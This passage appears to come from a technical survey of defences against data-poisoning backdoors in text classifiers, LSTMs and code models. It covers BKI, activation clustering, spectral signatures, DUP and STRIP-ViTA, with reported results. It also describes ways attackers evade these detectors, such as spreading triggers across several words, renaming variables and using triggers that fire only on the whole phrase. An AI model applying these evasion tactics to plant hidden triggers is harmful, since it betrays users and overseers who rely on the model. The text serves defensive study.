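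BKI picked a word from the trigger sentence in all 24 cases. Its precision was lowest for the trigger "it's never too late to mend" on IMDB, where it picked "late", a word that film reviewers also use. There it removed all 500 poisoned reviews along with about 53 clean ones, a negligible loss in a set of 25,000.

The 10–15% attack success left on IMDB probably comes from ordinary classification errors rather than a surviving backdoor. The clean IMDB model misclassifies 13.3% of unmodified test reviews, and with only two classes, every misclassified review from the other class lands in the target class. A model with no backdoor would therefore show an "attack success" of roughly this size. The comparison is approximate because the error rate may differ between positive and negative reviews, and Chen and Dai do not report how often the clean model puts triggered reviews in the target class.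 With more classes, errors spread over many wrong labels, which helps to explain the much lower figures on DBpedia and 20 newsgroups.

The 11.7% success rate on Reuters is harder to dismiss. It came from the trigger "bind the sack before it be full", with news about grain as the target class, and BKI missed nine of the 260 poisoned texts. Another trigger with the same target class had a success rate of only 3.3% after BKI had removed every poisoned text. But the number of missed texts does not determine the success rate by itself, since BKI missed 13 texts with the trigger "no cross, no crown", which targeted reports about crude oil, and the success rate was 0.7%.

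A few poisoned texts left in the training set can keep an attack partly effective, as a second version of BKI shows. This version scores pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, which raised precision to at least 98.6% but lowered recall in some cases to between 82% and 92%. On DBpedia, with the trigger "it caught a lot of people's attention", the single-word version missed 2 of 280 poisoned texts and left an attack success rate of 0.3%. The word-pair version missed 24, less than 0.2% of the training set, and the attack still worked 14.3% of the time.

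The defender could often remove the remaining poisoned texts too. Every poisoned text contains the whole trigger sentence, so once BKI has found "aspects", the defender can delete every text that contains the word, whether or not it is among that text's keywords. That would raise recall to 100% but delete more clean texts, which is worthwhile unless the word is common. Reading a few of the removed texts would help even more, because the defender would see the same sentence repeated and could then search for it.

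### Running BKI on clean data

BKI always flags a word as a suspected trigger, because some entry in the dictionary must have the highest $g$. A defender who runs BKI without knowing whether the training set is poisoned will therefore lose some clean texts even if it is not. Chen and Dai measured this loss on the four original datasets.

| Dataset | Clean texts removed | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
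|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.92% (230) | 86.66% | 85.85% |
| DBpedia | 6.91% (967) | 96.69% | 95.73% |
| 20 newsgroups | 2.48% (373) | 81.63% | 78.55% |
| Reuters | 1.96% (128) | 90.88% | 90.70% |

The three-point fall on 20 newsgroups may be partly chance, since the six trojaned models on that dataset already ranged from 78.7% to 82.3%.

The loss on DBpedia probably comes from the choice of $\alpha$. Each class has 1,000 texts, but the formula ranks words higher the more frequent they are, up to $\alpha n$ = 1,400. A keyword found in only one class can never reach that number, so in clean data it ranks higher the more texts of that class share it. The 967 removed texts are almost as many as a whole class, but they can hardly all have come from one, because accuracy fell by only one point and a model that failed on an entire class would lose about seven. More likely, BKI picked a word that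 matters in several classes, such as "born" for artists, athletes and politicians, and the final step removed texts from all of them.

The defender could reduce this loss by setting $\alpha$ according to the size of a class instead of the whole dataset, and by removing only texts with the label under which the suspect word ranked first. Neither change should lower recall much, since all the poisoned texts share a label. Scoring word pairs, which Chen and Dai did test, cut the loss to 3.35% on DBpedia and 0.60% on 20 newsgroups.

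### The cost of deleting every word

The first score comes from a single pass through each text. The second needs an extra pass for every word, because BKI deletes the words one at a time. IMDB reviews average 231 words, so 25,000 of them require about 5.8 million extra passes, equivalent to running the whole training set through the network 231 times. OpenBackdoor, an open-source toolkit that includes a version of BKI, trains its detection model for ten epochs (passes over the data) by default. A training pass takes perhaps three times as long because it also calculates gradients, but scoring the words would still take several times longer than training.

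DBpedia entries are short, so the same calculation gives only about 640,000 extra passes there. The defender has to do this only once, before deployment, and a graphics processor can handle many shortened texts in parallel. In a recurrent network, deleting the fortieth word does not affect the states at the first thirty-nine, so the program can store those states and restart from there, which roughly halves the work. The defender could also delete only the most suspicious words in each text, for example the top twenty according to $f_1$. On IMDB, that would reduce the total to 500,000 passes at most, but it could miss a trigger word that causes no large jump when the network reads it.

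### One backdoor, one repeated word, enough copies

Chen and Dai assume that the attacker plants only one backdoor, so BKI searches for only one word. If the training set contains two unrelated triggers, BKI removes the texts containing one and leaves the other intact. The defender could retrain and run BKI again, but the method has no rule for when to stop. It flags a word in every round, so once the poisoned texts are gone, each further round removes clean ones. A person can prevent some of this loss by checking the flagged word and the texts it came from before deleting anything.

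BKI also depends on the poisoned texts having a word in common. An attacker could exploit this by using ten trigger words, each in 50 of the 500 poisoned texts. With an average score of 1.2, each word would have a $g$ of about 10.4 and would still outrank the common word in the earlier example. BKI would find the first trigger word, remove its 50 texts and leave the other 450. The attack would be less reliable, however, because the model would train on only 50 examples of each trigger word. BKI also has no fixed word to find when the trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style.

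InterRNN may miss a backdoor trained to respond only to a complete trigger phrase. BKI could find such a backdoor more easily, because it deletes words from texts that contain the whole phrase. If the backdoor needs every word, removing any one of them switches it off, so each should receive a high $f_2$. Chen and Dai did not test this kind of trigger.

Their experiments also provide little evidence about small amounts of poison, since the poisoning rate was never below 2%. The ranking formula can tolerate fairly small amounts. In the example with 25,000 texts, a trigger word with an average score of 1.2 still ranks level with the common word when only about ten poisoned texts contain it. But the average score may be lower when there is less poison. Dai and Chen's backdoor was much less reliable at a poisoning rate of 0.5% than at 2%, and a model that has learned the trigger this imperfectly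 may react to it less sharply. The trigger words would then fall outside the top five more often. Such an attack is weaker, but a backdoor that works more than half the time is still dangerous.

### Independent tests of BKI

The main independent test of BKI is in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), a benchmark by Cui, Yuan and colleagues, who also developed OpenBackdoor. They tested BKI on BERT, a Transformer, but not on an LSTM. They poisoned 10% of the training texts in three datasets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), HSOL (toxic language) and AG's News (news in four categories). One attack inserted meaningless words such as "cf", and another inserted a sentence, as Dai and Chen had done. The last column of the table gives the attack success rate after removing all the poisoned texts and no others, which is the best result any filter could achieve.

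| Dataset | Trigger | No defence | BKI | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Word | 100% | 15.8% | 12.3% |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 100% | 33.6% | 15.4% |
| HSOL | Word | 99.8% | 100% | 7.8% |
| HSOL | Sentence | 100% | 100% | 8.0% |
| AG's News | Word | 100% | 93.7% | 0.9% |
| AG's News | Sentence | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |

On SST-2, BKI nearly matches the perfect filter against word triggers and does reasonably well against sentence triggers. On the other two datasets it is almost useless, even against the kind of trigger it found every time in Chen and Dai's experiments. Cui and colleagues also tried triggers based on syntax and style. BKI lowered the success rates of those attacks by at most 1.4 percentage points, and on SST-2 it left them slightly higher.

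Cui and colleagues explain that BKI cannot handle triggers that are not words because it looks for suspicious words. This accounts for the results on syntax and style but not for the failures on HSOL and AG's News, where the trigger was a word or a fixed sentence. Those failures cannot be due to too few copies of the trigger either, because with a poisoning rate of 10% and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the trigger appears in almost exactly the number of texts that gives the highest weight in the ranking formula.

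The switch from an LSTM to BERT is a plausible cause. In an LSTM, $f_1$ uses the difference between two consecutive hidden states to measure what the second word added. BERT processes all the words of a text together, so $f_1$ has no direct equivalent. The deletion score still makes sense, but it works poorly if a trigger sentence can activate the backdoor with one word missing, and $f_1$ is no longer available to compensate.

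Text length may contribute. HSOL messages average only 14 words, far fewer than the texts in Chen and Dai's datasets, so five keywords make up about a third of a typical message and many of them must be ordinary words. But BKI worked on SST-2, whose sentences are nearly as short, at 19 words. The benchmark also chose the texts to poison at random from all classes, so some already belonged to the target class. Deleting the trigger from such a text should change the final state less, because the rest of the text points to the same label. But this should affect SST-2, which has two classes, more than AG's News, which has four, and the results were the opposite.

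The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against BKI for LSTMs, but it does show that the method's success depends on the dataset or the network in ways that Chen and Dai's own 24 trials did not reveal. A defender who wants to use BKI on a new task could first plant their own trigger in a copy of the training data and check whether BKI finds it.

*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) gives a different reason for BKI's failures. It argues that BKI and ONION, which removes words that make a sentence less natural, fail against stealthy attacks because those attacks generate fluent sentences. Fluency is a good explanation for ONION's failures but not for BKI's, because BKI never checks whether a text reads naturally. Most of Chen and Dai's triggers were ordinary, fluent expressions, and BKI found them. BKI misses a fluent trigger only if the trigger's wording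 varies between texts.

Researchers continued to use BKI as a baseline for a few years. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), a study of backdoors that language models help to write, included it among five existing defences. *BeDKD* (2025) compares a new defence, tested on BERT, with five others but not with BKI. The 2026 evidence about BKI is indirect. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes an attack on large language models that rewrites text in an emotional tone, which acts as the trigger. The researchers tested it against CUBE, a clustering filter that reduced attack success more than BKI did in the 2022 benchmark. On the TREC dataset, CUBE flagged none of the poisoned texts. BKI would probably do no better unless the rewritten texts happened to share a conspicuous word.

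The problem Chen and Dai addressed is still current. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) also assumes a defender who has the poisoned training set but knows neither the trigger nor the target label, though it aims to repair the trojaned model. BKI's reliance on labels has become more of a restriction as language models have moved from classifying text to writing it. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that a related filter from 2023 works only for classification because it removes words that correlate strongly with one label. BKI's dictionary has the same limitation, because an LSTM that translates sentences or predicts the next word has no small set of classes under which to group the keywords. A defender would first have to decide which outputs count as the same.

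## Finding poisoned examples as outliers in learned representations

BKI fails if the poisoned texts have no word in common. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two methods from 2018, also begin by training a network on the suspect data, but they then compare the vectors that the network computes for whole examples instead of looking for words. A clean example of the target class has its label because of its content, while a poisoned example has it because of the trigger. If the network has learned to use both the content and the trigger, it should compute different vectors for the two kinds of example even though they lead to the same output.

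### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the values the network passes to its final classification step:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and save the last hidden layer's activations.
3. Separate the saved vectors by class and reduce each one to ten numbers with independent component analysis, because distances between very long vectors are a poor guide to similarity.
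4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means also splits a clean class in two. Comparing the cluster sizes is a quick check. In the experiments, clean classes split 70 to 30 at most, while in a class with 15% poison the smaller cluster usually held about 15% of the examples. A slower but more reliable test is to remove a cluster, train a new model on the remaining data and use it to classify the removed examples. The new model has not learned the trigger, so it should assign poisoned examples to their original class. If $l$ of the removed examples get the label they already had and $p$ get the most common other label, a ratio $l/p$ below 1 indicates poison.

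Chen and colleagues tested the method mainly on images, but they also poisoned a set of short film reviews by adding the signature "-travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews and labelling them negative. The method separated the poisoned reviews from the genuine negative ones without error. The ratio $l/p$ was 0.01 for the poisoned class and 315.5 for the same class without poison. A list of the most typical words in the small cluster included the signature, so a person reading the list could have identified the trigger.

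The classifier in this test was a convolutional network, so the result does not show that the method works on LSTMs. The trigger was also easy to detect because it was a unique string in a fixed place. This signature would probably also stand out in an LSTM's final hidden state if it came at the end of a text, but a fluent trigger sentence in the middle of a long review might not.

### Spectral signatures

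Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. For each class, they take the vectors $R(x_i)$ from a late layer, subtract their mean $\hat{R}$, and use singular value decomposition to find the direction $v$ along which the centred vectors vary most. The score is the squared projection on that direction:

$$\tau_i = \left( (R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v \right)^2$$

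If the defender expects at most $\varepsilon$ poisoned examples in a class, the method removes the $1.5\varepsilon$ examples with the highest scores, and the defender trains a new model on the rest.

Suppose a class contains eight clean vectors, four at (0, 0.5) and four at (0, −0.5), and two poisoned ones at (4, 0). The mean is (0.8, 0), so centring moves the clean vectors to (−0.8, ±0.5) and the poisoned ones to (3.2, 0). The squared coordinates add up to 25.6 horizontally and 2 vertically, so $v$ is the horizontal direction. Each clean vector scores 0.8² = 0.64 and each poisoned one 3.2² = 10.24. With $\varepsilon$ = 2, the method removes both poisoned vectors and one clean one.

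If the clean vectors are spread further apart, to (0, ±2), the vertical sum rises to 32 and $v$ becomes the vertical direction. The clean vectors then score 4 and the poisoned ones score 0, so the method removes only clean vectors. Activation clustering would also fail. The tightest split into two clusters puts four clean vectors in one cluster and the other four with the poisoned pair in the other. Clusters of four and six are similar enough in size that the class looks clean.

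A lemma by Tran and colleagues gives a condition under which the method is certain to work. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the means of the clean and the poisoned vectors, let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and let $\varepsilon$ now be the poisoned share of the class. The scores separate the two groups almost completely if

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

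To meet this condition, the means must be about 7.7σ apart when the poisoned share is 10%, and about 24.5σ apart when it is 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work at smaller distances. A small amount of poison is harder to find because a few examples contribute little to the variation that determines $v$.

Tran and colleagues trained an image classifier on 5,000 pictures per class, plus 250 or 500 poisoned ones in the target class. Their method usually removed all the poisoned pictures or all but a few. In the worst case they list for this network, it left 57 of 250, but the attack success rate after retraining still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The method did not work when applied directly to the pixels. The network has to amplify the trigger first, which it does because the trigger predicts the label so well.

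### Recurrent models of source code

Both methods, like BKI, rely on a small set of labels. Networks that output sequences of words have no such set, and they compute many vectors for each input. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) adapts spectral signatures to these networks. The paper's two models take the body of a Java or Python function and predict its name. One is an encoder–decoder model built from two-layer bidirectional LSTMs with 512 units. Its encoder processes the program token by token, and its decoder outputs the name word by word. The other, code2seq, encodes paths through the program's syntax tree instead.

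Before each output word, both decoders compute a context vector, a weighted average of the encoder's vectors that emphasises the parts of the input relevant to that word. A three-word name therefore has three context vectors. The adapted method pools the context vectors of all examples, finds the main directions of variation, and gives each example the score of its most suspicious vector:

$$s(x_i) = \max_j \lVert (c_i^{(j)} - \hat{R}) V^T \rVert_2$$

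Here $c_i^{(j)}$ is the context vector for the $j$-th output word, $\hat{R}$ is the mean of all context vectors, and $V$ contains the top $k$ directions instead of one. In the example with clean vectors at (0, ±2), using both directions corrects the failure by giving the poisoned vectors a score of 3.2 and the clean ones about 2.2. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi chose $k = 10$ after finding that more directions often helped, especially at low poisoning rates.

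The triggers were pieces of dead code, which never runs and so leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The fixed trigger was a line that prints a message if a random number between 0 and 1 is negative. The varying trigger was a randomly generated "if" or "while" statement with an impossible condition. Compilers can't reliably delete such code, because even an advanced one may not recognise that a sine is never below −2. The attacker wanted the model to output either a fixed name, "create entry", or the correct name with "new" in front. The Java LSTM learned the fixed name easily, producing it for at least 97% of triggered inputs even at a poisoning rate of 1%. Adding "new" worked in at most 70% of cases at a rate of 10%.

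The table gives the recall on the Java data, which contained about 490,000 training functions before poisoning. The encoder output is the final hidden and cell states for the LSTM, and the average of the path vectors for code2seq.

| Attacker's output | Trigger | Poisoning rate | LSTM, encoder output | LSTM, context vectors | code2seq, encoder output | code2seq, context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
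| Fixed name | Fixed | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 0% | 64.5% |
| Fixed name | Fixed | 5% | 100% | 100% | 17.6% | 96.9% |
| Fixed name | Varying | 1% | 3.9% | 0% | 0% | 34.2% |
| Fixed name | Varying | 5% | 99.9% | 100% | 6.0% | 96.0% |
| "new" + name | Fixed | 5% | 48.2% | 99.8% | 12.9% | 96.7% |
| "new" + name | Fixed | 10% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 31.9% | 97.7% |
| "new" + name | Varying | 5% | 98.6% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 93.0% |
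| "new" + name | Varying | 10% | 99.0% | 93.7% | 27.1% | 97.6% |

For the LSTM, the encoder output is the better choice overall. On the Python data, its recall was at least 99.8% for all eight attacks, and none of them worked after retraining. The trigger's position may have helped. The fixed trigger was at the beginning of the function, where the backward half of a bidirectional LSTM finishes, so that half would have read the trigger just before producing its final state. A trigger in the middle of the function would be a harder test.

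On the Java data, the method did not find the varying trigger with either representation at a poisoning rate of 1%, and the attack succeeded as often after cleaning as before. High recall did not always remove the backdoor either. In code2seq, the method found 96% of the examples with the varying trigger at a rate of 5%, but the attack still worked 31.6% of the time. About 26,000 functions are poisoned at that rate, so the method missed about 1,000.

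Cleaning reduced accuracy only slightly on the Java data. On the Python data at a poisoning rate of 10%, where the method discards 15% of the training set, the F1 score for predicted names was between 23.4 and 24.9, compared with 26.7 for a model trained on clean data.

### Which vectors contain the trace

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also compared six representations of the LSTM model on the Java data. The columns give recall for the fixed name at a 5% poisoning rate and for the added "new" at 10%.

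| Representation | Fixed name, fixed trigger | Fixed name, varying trigger | "new", fixed trigger | "new", varying trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 100% | 99.99% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| All context vectors | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 93.7% |
| Mean context vector | 100% | 99.99% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| All decoder states | 100% | 99.99% | 24.0% | 53.0% |
| Mean decoder state | 100% | 99.99% | 29.0% | 37.6% |
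| Mean input embedding | 3.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

Any of the network's internal vectors works for detecting poisoned examples when the attacker replaces the whole name. If the attacker only adds "new", averaging the context vectors works very badly, but taking their maximum avoids the problem. The failure of averaging makes sense if the backdoor mainly affects the step that writes the extra word, because averaging mixes that step's vector with the normal ones for the rest of the name.

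The lowest figures are worse than chance. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the method removes 15% of the data, so random removal would catch about 15% of the poisoned examples, but removal based on the mean context vector catches less than 5%. The main directions of variation in these vectors evidently reflect differences between ordinary programs, as in the example with the clean vectors at (0, ±2), so unusual clean functions get the highest scores. A defender who chooses the wrong representation may therefore discard clean data and keep nearly all the poisoned examples. As with BKI, the defender could discover this beforehand by running a trial with a planted trigger.

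### Less conspicuous triggers

An attacker can also make the poisoned vectors resemble clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that carry correct labels and don't visibly contain the trigger. For each pair of classes, the target class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The spectral signatures defense removed 135 images, but in most pairs it removed no poisoned ones.

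*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents AFRAIDOOR, an attack on models of source code that renames variables instead of inserting dead code. The attacker trains a small two-layer LSTM on clean data and uses its gradients to choose new names that push each program towards the target output. Every program gets different names, so the poisoned examples don't form a tight group, and the changes move them towards the clean examples that already have that output.

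The researchers tested the attack on three Transformers, CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5, against Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's defence. When the models wrote short descriptions of functions, the defence found 94.7% of the examples with fixed triggers and 95.0% of those with varying triggers, but only 1.4% of those with renamed variables. When the models predicted function names, it found 89.5%, 74.5% and 29.8% respectively. Activation clustering did not separate the poisoned examples well for any of the three triggers, so its perfect result on film reviews does not carry over to these models.

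Backdoors that data owners add as watermarks, to prove that someone trained on their code, can be just as hard to find. In *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025), spectral signatures had a detection rate of only 4.4% to 6.6% for the proposed watermark when 5% of the examples contained it, roughly the same as random selection.

However, in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite on CodeBERT and CodeT5. With 5% of the data poisoned and the usual settings, fixed and varying dead-code triggers still worked at least 98% of the time after cleaning and retraining, while AFRAIDOOR's success rate fell to 0%. They suggest that variable renaming, which AFRAIDOOR uses, needs more poisoned examples to work. With the best settings they found, about 0.33% of the remaining data was poisoned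 for AFRAIDOOR and 0.17% for the fixed trigger, yet only the fixed trigger still worked, in 28% of cases. The need for more examples helps to explain the success rates, but not the difference in detection between the studies. If 0.33% of the data is still poisoned after 15% has been removed, recall is about 94%, compared with the 1.4% that Yang, Xu and colleagues measured on the same kind of task. The outcome seems to depend on the models and settings at least as much as on the trigger.

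### How much to remove

The rule of removing 1.5 times the expected amount of poison requires an estimate that defenders rarely have. If 5% of the data is poisoned but the defender expects 1%, the method removes 1.5% of the data and can't find more than 30% of the poison. If the defender expects 10%, the method removes 15% of the data, and at least two thirds of that is clean.

The best number of directions also depends on the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues tried 28 configurations against nine attacks. At a poisoning rate of 1%, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average with ten or more directions and 97.8% with three or fewer. At 5% and 10% they recommend few directions, but the evidence is weak because the averages differ by only 6.4 and 1.5 percentage points, less than the uncertainty in either average. In five of the nine attacks, some configuration did better than the usual one,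 in one case lowering the success rate from 100% to 4.3%. But the researchers identified these configurations by launching the attack against each retrained model, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

Le and colleagues propose treating a test score far above published results for the same task as a warning sign of heavy poisoning. If the defender sets aside part of the suspect data for testing, that part is poisoned too, and a trojaned model answers the poisoned examples perfectly, which raises its score. In their experiments, a poisoning rate of 10% raised the score on a standard measure of text similarity from 17.7 to about 26. At 1% the difference was less than two points, too small to be a useful warning.

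### Comparing layers at run time

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need the training set, so someone who has only the finished model can't use them. T-Miner, which scans such models, generates candidate triggers and applies an outlier test to them. Other methods look for outliers among live inputs by comparing them with a small set of trusted clean examples. DAN (2022) measures how far an input's vectors lie from the clean ones across all layers. BadActs (2024) counts the neurons whose values fall outside their normal range, much like the monitor that Yang and colleagues at GE Research had proposed for LSTM agents.

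Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DUP*, combine a distance with a spectral score. DUP first selects the three layers that best separate the classes in the clean examples. In each, it computes the Mahalanobis distance between the input's vector $f_i(x)$ and the clean mean $c_i$:

$$M_i(x) = \sqrt{(f_i(x) - c_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} (f_i(x) - c_i)}$$

Using the covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean inputs vary little. This reduces the problem that made the plain spectral method fail in the example with widely spread clean vectors.

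The spectral score measures how the representation changes from layer to layer. DUP subtracts each layer's vector from the next, collects the differences in a matrix, and divides the matrix's largest singular value by the sum of all its singular values. For example, singular values of 6, 1 and 1 give a score of 0.75, while three equal values give 0.33. A high score means that the changes are mostly in one direction, which Hu and colleagues regard as a likely effect of a trigger. DUP then puts both scores on a common scale, takes a weighted average, and sets a threshold that flags about 5% of clean inputs.

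Hu and colleagues tested DUP on BERT, BART, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, all of them Transformers, with three text datasets and four kinds of trigger. The averages were:

| Detector | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | 48.4% | 17.6% |
| BadActs | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| DUP | 6.3% | 5.9% |

DUP caught almost all inputs with a fixed trigger sentence like Dai and Chen's, with a FAR of at most 3% on short film reviews for all four models. It did worse when the trigger was a sentence structure, missing 44% of those inputs on BERT. These results may not hold for weaker poisoning, because the attacker poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than in most of the LSTM experiments.

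DUP also uses the flagged inputs to repair the model. It trains a small set of added weights to change the model's answers on these inputs while keeping its answers on clean examples correct. On the film reviews, this lowered the attack success rate to at most 5.8%. When the attacker had made poisoned examples resemble clean ones in BERT's internal representations, up to 12.3% of attacks still worked after the repair.

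The spectral score contributes less than the design suggests. It made a large difference in only one of 12 comparisons on the film reviews, and it slightly worsened detection in two. Most of the improvement over DAN probably comes from selecting the layers.

The distance could be tried on an LSTM's final state with little change, but the spectral score would need more adaptation. A two-layer LSTM gives only one difference between layers, so the matrix has a single singular value and the score is always 1. The defender could instead use the differences between successive hidden states, which BKI already uses to score words. But a long review would yield hundreds of differences and a short one only a few, so the defender would need a separate threshold for each range of text lengths.

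## Testing each input by altering it

DAN, BadActs and DUP check a live input using the vectors it produces inside the network. STRIP-ViTA, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs only the network's output probabilities. It alters the input many times and checks whether the network's confidence in its answer stays high. Replacing most of the words in a credit card complaint with words from other complaints should lower a classifier's confidence about the topic. A text with a trigger should keep its label as long as the trigger remains, because the attacker trained the backdoor to override the rest of the text.

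### Replacing 70% of the words

STRIP-ViTA extends STRIP, the same group's detector for images, to text and audio. For text it works as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the input. The main experiments use 100.
2. For each copy, draw a text at random from a set of clean texts.
3. Rank the words of that text by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the whole collection.
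4. Choose 70% of the positions in the copy at random and put the highest-ranking words there.
5. Run all the copies through the network and calculate the entropy of each prediction.
6. Average the entropies and flag the input if the average is at or below a threshold.

In symbols, with $y_{n,i}$ for the probability that the network gives to class $i$ for copy $n$, and $M$ for the number of classes, the average is

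$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i} \log_2 y_{n,i}$$

With two classes, a prediction of 50% to 50% has an entropy of 1, and a prediction of 99% to 1% has an entropy of about 0.08.

The defender sets a separate threshold for each deployed model, using only clean inputs. They calculate $H$ for each of, say, 2,000 clean texts, sort the results and choose the false rejection rate (FRR) they can accept. For an FRR of 1%, the threshold is the 20th lowest value.

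Gao and colleagues describe $H$ as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula averages the network's uncertainty about each copy and ignores disagreement between copies. If the network confidently classifies 50 copies of a clean text as positive and 50 as negative, $H$ is close to 0 and the detector wrongly flags the text. Taking the entropy of the averaged predictions would give a value close to 1. The published version therefore works best when the network is uncertain about the altered copies of clean texts.

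### Results on LSTMs

Gao and colleagues tested the method on two bidirectional LSTMs, one for IMDB film reviews and one that sorts consumer complaints about financial products into ten classes. The IMDB trigger consisted of seven unrelated words, such as "jerky", "radiant" and "tents", at fixed positions in a 100-word text. The complaints trigger had ten words in a 150-word text. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on the film reviews and 99.5% of the time on the complaints. The table gives the false acceptance rate (FAR) at four thresholds.

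| FRR | IMDB, LSTM, replacements from both classes | IMDB, LSTM, replacements from the opposite class | Complaints, LSTM | Complaints, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5% | 0.65% | 1.3% | 0.05% |
| 3% | 10.3% | 2.05% | 3.5% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 24.0% | 7.1% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.5% | 32.6% | 19.9% | 36.9% | 13.1% |

The second IMDB column shows the effect of a change that Gao and colleagues made for tasks with two classes. The network first classifies the input, and the replacement words come only from texts of the class it did not predict. When they come from both classes, about half the copies of a positive review receive words from another positive review, so the network remains confident and the clean review looks triggered. Words from negative reviews produce a mix of positive and negative text. With this change, the threshold for an FRR of 3% rises from 0.18 to 0.29,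 which confirms that the network is less certain about altered copies of clean texts.

Gao and colleagues report an average FAR of 1.1% for text at an FRR of 3%. That figure matches the mean of the better IMDB result and the convolutional network's result on complaints, which excludes the LSTM's 3.5%. The two LSTMs have an average FAR of 2.8%.

The method also works against several backdoors at once, which Backdoor Keyword Identification does not. Gao and colleagues trained the complaints LSTM with ten triggers, one for each class. At an FRR of 5%, the FAR was below 3% for every trigger. When all ten triggers led to the same class, the FAR was below 2% at an FRR of 3%. However, the models' accuracy on clean complaints fell from 78.9% to about 64%, so they would probably have failed an ordinary accuracy test.

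Checking each input with 20 altered copies raised the processing time from 12 to 49 milliseconds per review and from 84 to 118 milliseconds per complaint. Gao and colleagues used 20 copies for these timings because they had found that adding more hardly changes the spread of entropies for clean inputs. The error rates in the table come from 100 copies, so they may not apply at these speeds.

### How much of the trigger survives

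Replacing 70% of the words also often damages or removes the trigger. A one-word trigger survives in only about 30 of 100 copies. The other 70 behave like copies of a clean text and raise the average entropy.

If a trigger has $k$ words and any one of them is enough to activate the backdoor, the share of copies that still activate it is $1 - 0.7^k$. Suppose the entropy is 0.08 for these copies and 0.6 for the rest. The table compares the resulting average entropies with the attack success rates that Gao and colleagues measured on the complaints LSTM for triggers of different lengths.

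| Trigger words | Copies that keep at least one | Average entropy in this example | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.44 | 69.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 0.33 | 98.1% |
| 3 | 66% | 0.26 | 97.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.17 | 97.9% |
| 7 | 92% | 0.12 | 99.1% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.09 | 99.9% |

With the IMDB threshold of 0.29, the detector would catch triggers of three or more words in this example and miss shorter ones. The main experiments used triggers of seven and ten words, which are easy to detect. Gao and colleagues found that the FAR falls as the trigger gets longer. They argue that an attacker gains little from a short trigger because the attack becomes less reliable, and they report a low FAR at every length if the defender accepts an FRR of about 5%. Their argument holds for a one-word trigger, but the attack already succeeds 98% of the time with two words.

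Detection is harder if the attacker has trained the backdoor to respond only to the complete trigger. InterRNN may also miss this kind of backdoor. If the trigger has $k$ words, the share of copies that keep all of them is $0.3^k$, which is 2.7% for three words and 0.2% for five, so STRIP-ViTA would find almost nothing unusual. Lowering the replacement rate would preserve more of the trigger, but it would also make the altered copies of clean texts easier to classify, so their entropy would fall too.

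A trigger that works only on inputs from one class causes a related problem. When words from other texts replace most of a mortgage complaint, the altered copy may no longer count as a mortgage complaint, in which case the trigger stops working. Gao and colleagues left detecting such triggers as an open problem.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, a detector with an FRR of 3% raises about 300 false alarms for each true one. With $r$ for the share of inputs that contain the trigger, the number of false alarms for each attack caught is

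$$\frac{\text{FRR} \times (1 - r)}{(1 - \text{FAR}) \times r}$$

The next table applies this to the complaints LSTM, for a million inputs of which 100 contain the trigger.

| FRR | False alarms | Attacks caught | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 99 | 507 |
| 3% | 29,997 | 97 | 311 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 124 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 63 | 79 |

Lowering the FRR from 3% to 0.5% removes five sixths of the false alarms but lets through more than a third of the attacks. Even then, fewer than 2% of the flagged texts are attacks. Rejecting every flagged text would turn away thousands of legitimate customers, and having people read the flagged texts would require a large staff.

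The defender can make false alarms less disruptive more easily than it can make them rarer. For example, the system could send flagged texts to a second classifier from a different supplier, which is unlikely to contain the same backdoor, so a false alarm would require only one extra prediction. The defender could also look for words that flagged texts share, since every text correctly flagged for a fixed trigger contains that trigger. If an attacker sends many triggered texts in a short time, so that one input in 100 contains the trigger, an FRR of 3% produces only about three false alarms for each true one.

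### Spoken commands

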